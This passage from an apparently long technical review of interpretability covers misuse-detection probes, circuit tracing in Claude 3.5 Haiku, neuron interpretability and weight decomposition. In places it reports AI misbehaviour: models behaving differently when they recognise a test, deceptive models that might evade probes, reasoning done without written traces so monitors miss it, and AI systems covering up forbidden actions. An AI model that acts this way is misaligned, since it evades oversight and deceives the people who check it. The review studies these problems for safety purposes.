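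Kramár and colleagues summarise each classifier with one weighted error rate, 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for the prompted model. They weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless requests will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack. This weighting makes sense for a product, but a classifier can miss many attacks and still have a low weighted error rate.

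Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with the prompted model, which rechecked only the prompts where the probe was uncertain. With about 8% of prompts rechecked, the combination had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

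In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and gives a new score at every token. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In their main test, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text.

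The same threshold gave very different results on other data. The probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test, but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. On single requests from another benchmark, it flagged 78.7% of the harmful ones and 5.7% of the harmless ones. A language model labelled the data, and Alfano and colleagues left out passages on which its judgement was unclear, so the figures exclude some of the hardest cases.

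They then replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could learn from what it flagged might do better.

### Deception, and what a probe can guarantee

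Researchers have also built probes for misalignment and for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Deception is harder to label than cyber misuse. An expert can often recognise a request for malware by reading it, but a false answer may be a lie or an honest mistake. If researchers collect examples by instructing a model to lie, a probe may learn to detect the instruction and miss lies told without it. A deceptive model might also try to evade probes, and Alfano and colleagues leave open whether probes would still work in that case, especially if developers use the probe's scores in training.

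Testing can support a guarantee about a probe's error rate on a stated distribution of inputs. For example, one text monitor in Alfano and colleagues' comparison flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 0.12%. A similar calculation works for a probe's false alarms or missed attacks, provided the test cases are a fair sample of the inputs the probe will receive.

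This is weaker than a contract in Meyer's sense, because it doesn't cover any particular input. Attackers can break its precondition on purpose by writing prompts unlike those in the test. Developers can also break it by accident when they train the model further, because a probe depends on the format of one model's activations, and training can change that format without affecting the model's answers. They therefore need to measure the error rate again after each update.

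## Replacement models for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the faithfulness of their features

A probe reads one variable that a researcher chose in advance. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to find a model's variables without choosing them beforehand. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, by training a network that is easier to interpret to imitate its MLP layers, and tracing how that network's parts combine to produce an answer. The explanations describe the imitating network, so their value depends on how closely that network matches Haiku.

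### Features learned from activity

The method grew out of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes the activity h at one layer, turns it into a much longer list of features a, and rebuilds h from that list:

a = ReLU(Eh + b), rebuilt h = Da + b′.

Training penalises active features, so only a few are active on any input. Researchers label a feature by reading the text that activates it. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a sparse autoencoder can give each overlapping feature its own unit.

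A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a network, but not how an MLP block computed them. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP blocks, which is otherwise difficult because each feature typically involves many neurons.

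For Haiku, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the stream at layer l, the features there are

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l)),

where JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output y(l) adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

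ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l).

Training minimises the squared error of these estimates, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ × the sum over all features i of tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ).

Here aᵢ is the feature's activity, and dᵢ is all of its output weights joined into one vector. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty no matter how active it is, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

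### From the transcoder to a graph

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder's estimates gives a complete replacement model, which can run on its own. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made this test fairly hard by using only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's predictions differ from the original's partly because each layer's errors feed into the next.

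To explain an answer, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model for that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the error y(l) − ŷ(l) at each layer and token, and add it back as a fixed correction. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token attends to each other token) and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because it was built to, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

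With everything else frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The input to feature t is a sum of separate contributions,

input to t = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + …,

where w₁ₜ is the total weight of all the routes from feature 1 to feature t that don't pass through another feature. Each contribution becomes an arrow in an attribution graph. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the errors. An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.

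Freezing attention leaves out why the model attends to one token rather than another. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute a letter, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph can't show.

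About a hundred features are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. The researchers prune the graph by keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so the researchers sort related features into groups by hand. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

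### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths combine rougher information, such as "about 30" and "about 59", and lead to features for sums near 92. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

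The feature for the pair of endings is an intermediate step that the architecture requires. Suppose a single feature were to detect every pair of numbers with a sum of 5, directly from features for the two numbers. Its input would have the form u(first number) + v(second number), so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

If both inputs on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. The feature would then also be wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model first needs features for narrower combinations, which a later layer can add up.

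Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They froze the attention patterns, reversed the sign of a group of features' activity, and measured the effect on later features and on the answer. Reversing the "ends in 6" group suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. Reversing the low-precision features instead suppressed the path for the sum's size and did not affect the last digit.

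This is good evidence for two separate paths, but weaker evidence about what each path computes. The answer 98 has the same last digit as 9 + 9, as if the second number's ending had replaced the first's. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, which has the same last digit as 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the digits.

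*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". As with the edits to Othello-GPT's board, the researchers could predict the new answer.

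However, some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. The method holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects that a graph predicts before that layer are guaranteed to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

### Why a graph is not a contract

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs are therefore useful for finding out that a mechanism exists, but much less useful for predicting what the model will do on the next prompt.

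The corrections and attention patterns in a graph are specific to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but becomes less accurate farther away. A contract would need to state how far the prompt can change before the graph becomes inaccurate, and the method doesn't provide that range.

The weights that connect features through the residual stream are the same for every prompt, so they seem a better basis for a general description. But because millions of features share the stream, nearly every pair has some connection. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. A connection has no effect if its two features are never active together, and reweighting the connections by how often the features are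 active together on real text produced a much more sensible list. The description then depends on a sample of text, though, and an unusual prompt might activate a pair that was never active together in the sample.

The cross-layer design can also hide steps. Suppose one MLP block detects a property and writes u to the stream, and the next block reads u and writes v. A transcoder could imitate this with two features, one for each block, or with a single feature that detects the property and writes both u and v. Both versions fit the data perfectly if u never has another source. If u and v have length 1, the feature's activity is 1 and c is 1, the sparsity penalty is 1.52λ for two features but only 0.89λ for one. Training therefore favours the version in which u has no effect on v. An engineer who relied on that version would wrongly expect that removing u would not affect v.

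### Features that change with a synonym

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. In their motivating example, a safety auditor reads the leading features of a request about cultivating a pathogen and blocks it. After a small rewording, the leading features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

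They tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five openly available models, comparing the 20 most active features before and after an edit. Their score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. For s shared features, the score is s/(40 − s), so a score of 0.27 means that about 9 of the 20 remain after the edit. The table shows the number of shared features calculated from their average scores at the layer with the least overlap.

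| Model | Tool | Features kept after one synonym | Features kept after a full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 16 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 15 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 13 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 14 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 13 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 14 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 14 | 7 |
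| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 11 | 4 |

Swapping one word for a synonym can therefore displace most of the leading features, but by this measure it did so only in GPT-2's sparse autoencoder. In the other cases, more than half of the leading features remained. Full paraphrases were much more disruptive. The researchers tested only some edits, so others could disrupt the features more.

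Features that change after a synonym edit can still be faithful. A synonym can alter the meaning in context, and GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word after 21% of the single-synonym edits. If the model's computation changes, a faithful description of it should change too. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness, since a replacement that always activated the same 20 features would get a perfect stability score. Sensible feature labels don't prove it either. Ladner and Althoff cite Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on random networks get interpretability scores similar to those trained on real ones.

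### A certified bound on the gap

Ladner and Althoff therefore measure faithfulness separately, as the largest difference between the replacement's output and the original's. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to an MLP block on a set of activity vectors if, for every vector h in the set,

every coordinate of MLP(h) − transcoder(h) is between −δ and δ.

For a sparse autoencoder, a verifier compares h with the reconstructed h. It places the two networks side by side and bounds the difference between them, as in Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits.

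The smallest valid δ is usually too hard to compute, so Ladner and Althoff bound it from below and above. They search for inputs that produce a large difference, and the largest difference they find is the lower bound. They then test candidate values with the verifier, and the smallest one it certifies is the upper bound.

For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified δ was below 1. Rewording a sentence changed the model's own residual stream by similar amounts, so the error could be as large as the effect an auditor is looking for. The certified δ was larger in later layers, and generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. The lower limit rose along with the certified one, so a weak verifier does not fully explain the large gaps in later layers.

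They next retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the whole range of possible differences over a set of inputs. The certified gap fell by about 90%. The number of active features also fell by 81%, to an average of 13.9, which should make them easier to read. Only two or three of the original top 20 features were provably kept, though more may survive in practice. Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2. This is reasonable given the 21% figure, but a model can change internally without changing its prediction, and the verifier's bounds are not exact.

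These certificates also fall short of a guarantee about sentences. Ideally, the verifier would start from the set of all synonym replacements and follow it through the model. Ladner and Althoff make this set manageable by allowing any mixture of a word's synonym vectors, which covers every combination without listing them. But the set grows too loose as it passes through the layers, so in the experiments they instead built a separate set at each layer from the activity that sample edits produced there. Each certificate holds for its set, but there is no proof that an untested edit stays inside that set.

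They plan to close this gap with a form of assume-guarantee reasoning that treats each transformer layer as a component. The verifier would assume that the activity entering a layer stays inside a box (a range for each coordinate) and prove that the activity leaving it stays inside the next layer's box.

If the verifier can't prove that a layer's output stays inside the next box, researchers could give the verifier more time, enlarge that box or retrain the model to be less sensitive. At present, the set at layer 6 of GPT-2 is about five times too small. Because each layer's features would describe the original model's activity, errors would not pass from one replacement to the next, as they can when a replacement model runs on its own. But a completed proof would cover only one sentence and its rewordings, and would guarantee numerical closeness rather than correct labels. Ladner and Althoff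 add that a replacement might have no feature for something unsafe.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, but that partial understanding has already been useful. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete test tasks.

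One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. They had spent much of 2024 largely trying to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but looking back, they could not say what a lower but non-zero error implied about a tool's usefulness. They learned more from specific predictions. For example, they expected classifiers built on a few legible features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but they mostly did not. Results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor.

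A simpler method also did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on a practical problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs, and say that their team disagrees about how much of it to do. They still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal, and consider attribution graphs a standard tool for anyone who already has trained transcoders.

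Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

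Lindsey emphasises urgency, whereas the DeepMind team put more weight on what its earlier methods had failed to deliver. One concern is that developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another concern is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to investigate what caused particular incidents. Current methods are better suited to these investigations than to providing guarantees, because an investigator can use an incomplete explanation.

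Work on decomposition continues. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available for popular open models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported in May that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether changing the feature will alter behaviour. In June, Anthropic described new work on sparse autoencoders by members of its fellowship programme. Other researchers are decomposing a model's weights directly instead of training an imitation of its layers. Some have returned to individual neurons, including Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that learned features are unnecessary because the network's neurons are already interpretable.

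## Single neurons and single connections described for every input

An attribution graph explains how a model handles one prompt. A description of a single neuron, or of the connection between two units, could apply to every prompt, because the weights stay the same after training. Many researchers gave up on interpreting neurons in the early 2020s and turned to learned features. In late 2026, several argued that neurons had been interpretable all along.

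### Why researchers moved away from neurons

A well-known problem case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to respond to several unrelated things. An engineer who sees only that the neuron is active can't tell which of them it is responding to.

Superposition is only one possible explanation, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If it is right, the mixture of concepts in any one neuron is arbitrary, and researchers need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

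Two studies of language models in 2023 seemed to confirm that single neurons are rarely interpretable. In the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

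### The case against superposition

Nick Cammarata started that OpenAI project and had earlier helped to find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. Now at the AI company Goodfire, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread this evidence, and that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (2026) reports in *推翻一切！* that pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also excite the neuron, while round objects suppress it. Researchers had relied on artificial images optimised to excite the neuron, and these showed whiskers and fur because the training data contained so many cats and dogs.

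In the other main example, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and later neurons seemed to recover it from that group. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons. The "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, and both the car and dog circuits use that information.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition by shrinking one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. The ten neurons remained interpretable but covered broader concepts. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. The test is weaker than it seems, because superposition should help most with rare features, and curves appear in almost every photograph.

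How easy neurons are to interpret also depends on the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% were. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activity varies most. That is compatible with Cammarata's view of older designs, but it means researchers have to check each kind of network separately.

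### Ninety per cent of poles

Cammarata's figures for language models count "poles". Many current language models use neurons that compute two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and combine them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)).

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, so g works as a gate. If g = 4, the activation is 11.8 when u = 3 and −11.8 when u = −3. If g = −4 and u = 3, the activation is only about −0.2. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Each sign is one pole and can serve a different function.

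In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%.

He explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had combined unrelated things.

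Observing this growth during training is useful evidence, because a few plausible steps can link almost any two concepts and the explanation would otherwise be too easy to apply. Even with a sensible history, an engineer can't predict the next branch.

Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too precisely. It depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool also makes mistakes because it used only earlier words. It listed jobs for the Titanic neuron that seemed unrelated but were often cases where the next word was "boat". The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects different models, tools and criteria, as well as any real discovery about neurons.

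### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions more directly. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote the descriptions, which the researchers then tested in three ways:

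- **Detection.** Given only the description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge estimated the neuron's activation at each token where it should be strong. Putting these estimates into the model in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair.
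- **Synthesis.** Using the description, a model wrote text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Synthesis is the most impressive result, because the description had to work on text outside the sample. Detection against random text is much easier, because the description "US states" would separate passages about Colorado from random passages almost as well as "Colorado" would. If a neuron rarely fires, a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would raise mostly false alarms, as with probes for rare attacks.

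Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits that cause and use them. Most neurons had only one group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Their descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, which they argue account for most of its influence. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) had reported nearly the opposite, that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a small share of its effect and that lower activations often come from very different inputs. The two results may partly reflect different cutoffs, since the top 3% includes much more than the very highest activations.

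### How many neurons a token needs

To show that weak activations matter little, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 expert neurons available at each layer for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But they did not change a shared expert that is active on every token. In the reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included.

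The reply also covers 23 open models, each measured at the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within a family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
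| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The number of neurons a model needs matters more than their share to someone who wants to read its computation. If researchers understood 97% of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs, about 8,600 would remain unexplained for every token.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for the model Tigges and colleagues used.

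### What a neuron adds to the stream

A description of when a neuron fires can miss its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, although its output has one obvious meaning. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

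They therefore read each neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the average effect of a change at an intermediate layer on the model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This result depends on the lens, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that noisy gradients from some token positions corrupt the lens's averages.

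Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This suggests that different layers share a format, which is encouraging for anyone looking for an interface. Facts are less modular, since researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. An engineer could therefore see what contributes to a fact but not find a single part to repair.

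This gap between labels and explanations helps explain the sceptical response to Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. They responded in October, before the companion study appeared. Still, Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because a researcher could label most neurons without knowing how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata leaves open how much the combinations matter.

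### Connections that do nothing or do harm

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied individual connections. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it in terms of tokens, word positions and transcoder features. For each pair of connected units, they multiplied the matrices along the route between them to get a single "virtual weight", which produced about 331 million in total.

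Training can't set all of these virtual weights independently. The direct route from input tokens to output tokens has 4,096 × 4,096 of them, or about 16.8 million, but it passes through a stream of only 256 dimensions, so about 2.1 million numbers determine them all. In a smaller example, with a two-dimensional stream and three output tokens whose directions are 120 degrees apart, moving the stream far enough along one token's direction to raise its score by 1 lowers the other two scores by 0.5, whether or not that helps.

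Turner and colleagues use "interference" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", favours "utions". The token "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

They measured two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. Effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions, in either direction:

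effectiveness = ½ × the average over text of Varₚ(a),

where a lists the weight's contributions to the output scores, and the variance weights each token by its probability p. Adding 3 to the score of a token with a one-in-a-million probability gives about 0.0000045. Adding 1 to the score of a token with a 30% probability gives 0.105, over 20,000 times as much. This is why the large weight to "utions" has so little effect.

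Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together at moderate levels of effectiveness, so the researchers couldn't remove one kind without losing some of the other. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, which is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

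Large weights can also mislead when a second path offsets their effect. One feature that responds to new lines in computer code gets its largest positive weights from word positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Someone who read only the direct weights would overestimate how much the feature depends on position.

Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would give a sparser description, but poor features can't explain the weight from "IN" to "utions", because it connects two ordinary tokens. Cammarata's case against superposition doesn't remove this problem either, because even perfectly interpretable neurons are connected through a crowded stream, and some of those connections are probably interference too.

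### A label is weaker than a contract

A neuron's formula already describes it exactly for every input. The formula gives the activation for any residual-stream vector, and the neuron always adds that activation times its output vector w. But the formula refers to thousands of coordinates that have no fixed meaning by themselves. A written description refers to things people understand, such as Colorado, but it is correct on most, but not all, of the text researchers have tried.

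To turn the description into a contract, someone would have to prove exactly which texts make the neuron fire. The proof would have to account for every earlier layer, because those layers convert the text into the vector that the neuron receives. A safety guarantee would also have to cover unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, tokens that cause strange behaviour, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Good results on these tests would make the descriptions more trustworthy, but an attacker could still search for an exception.

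Neurons can be useful without such guarantees. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected usually spotted harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They needed no extra training, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for removing hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead.

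## A language model's weights split into simple components

Neurons and learned features are units of activity, so describing one doesn't show which weights produce it. Researchers at Goodfire and their collaborators instead divide the weights themselves into parts, which they choose by testing what a network can do without on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a small but complete language model, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

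VPD had two predecessors. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in which each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the network's memory. Users also had to choose in advance how many components an input should use, and APD estimated each component's importance from gradients, which are often misleading. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which used much smaller components and learned their importance by removing random amounts of them. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that APD could barely handle. On language models, however, random removal missed serious errors, so VPD adds a search for the most damaging removals.

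### How the method divides the weights

A weight matrix W turns an input vector h into an output vector Wh. VPD writes the matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ,

where each u and v is a vector and Δ is the remainder. Each product uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of piece. It computes one number, v·h, and adds that multiple of u to the output. If v = (1, 1), u = (2, 0) and h = (3, 1), the piece computes 4 and outputs (8, 0). A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

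Countless sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. Training looks for a set with four properties:

1. Parameter faithfulness: the pieces add up to the original weights. The remainder makes this exactly true, and training keeps the remainder small.
2. Minimality: the network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
3. Mechanistic faithfulness: the needed pieces give the original output, whichever of the other pieces are present.
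4. Simplicity: each piece does as little computation as possible.

A second network learns to estimate the causal importance g of each piece at each token. A value of 1 means that the model can't do without the piece there, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference. Training penalises high values of g. It also runs the model with each piece multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

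where r is between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder always has g = 0. Some values of r are random. An optimiser called the adversary chooses the others, adjusting them repeatedly to make the predictions worse.

The last penalty encourages simplicity. It is roughly s × log₂(1 + s) for a piece that matters at s tokens in a batch, so the penalty is 25.4 for one piece that matters at eight tokens and 18.6 in total for two pieces that matter at four tokens each. Without this penalty, some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when v·h was positive and the other when it was negative, much like the two poles of the neurons Cammarata counted.

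### Pieces that cancel

Suppose a model gives a word a score of 10, and two of the model's pieces, A and B, contribute 4 and −4 to that score.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 |

Removing A and B together changes nothing, so a test that does this marks both as unneeded, although the model relies on each to cancel the other. The adversary would find the scores of 14 and 6, and training would then have to mark both pieces as important or find different pieces that don't cancel. Random strengths give a weaker signal because the average size of the error is only 1.33.

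The stricter test matters when researchers combine explanations. Suppose a second input needs A but not B. A single reduced model for both inputs would keep A and drop B, which would change the score on the first input to 14. If no combination of unneeded pieces affects the score, researchers can keep every piece that either input needs, and both explanations remain correct.

### How well the pieces reproduce the model

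Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on ordinary text. They used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain 28 million of those parameters. VPD could use up to 38,912 components but used 9,972, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token.

Each piece consists of at most 3,840 numbers, so describing the network on a single token takes under 3% as many numbers as the decomposed weights contain. Describing the whole network takes all 9,972 pieces, which together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, comparable to the original.

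The table shows the model's loss with different pieces removed. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

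In the last three rows, the model gets steadily worse as more of the other pieces are removed, so those pieces do have some effect.

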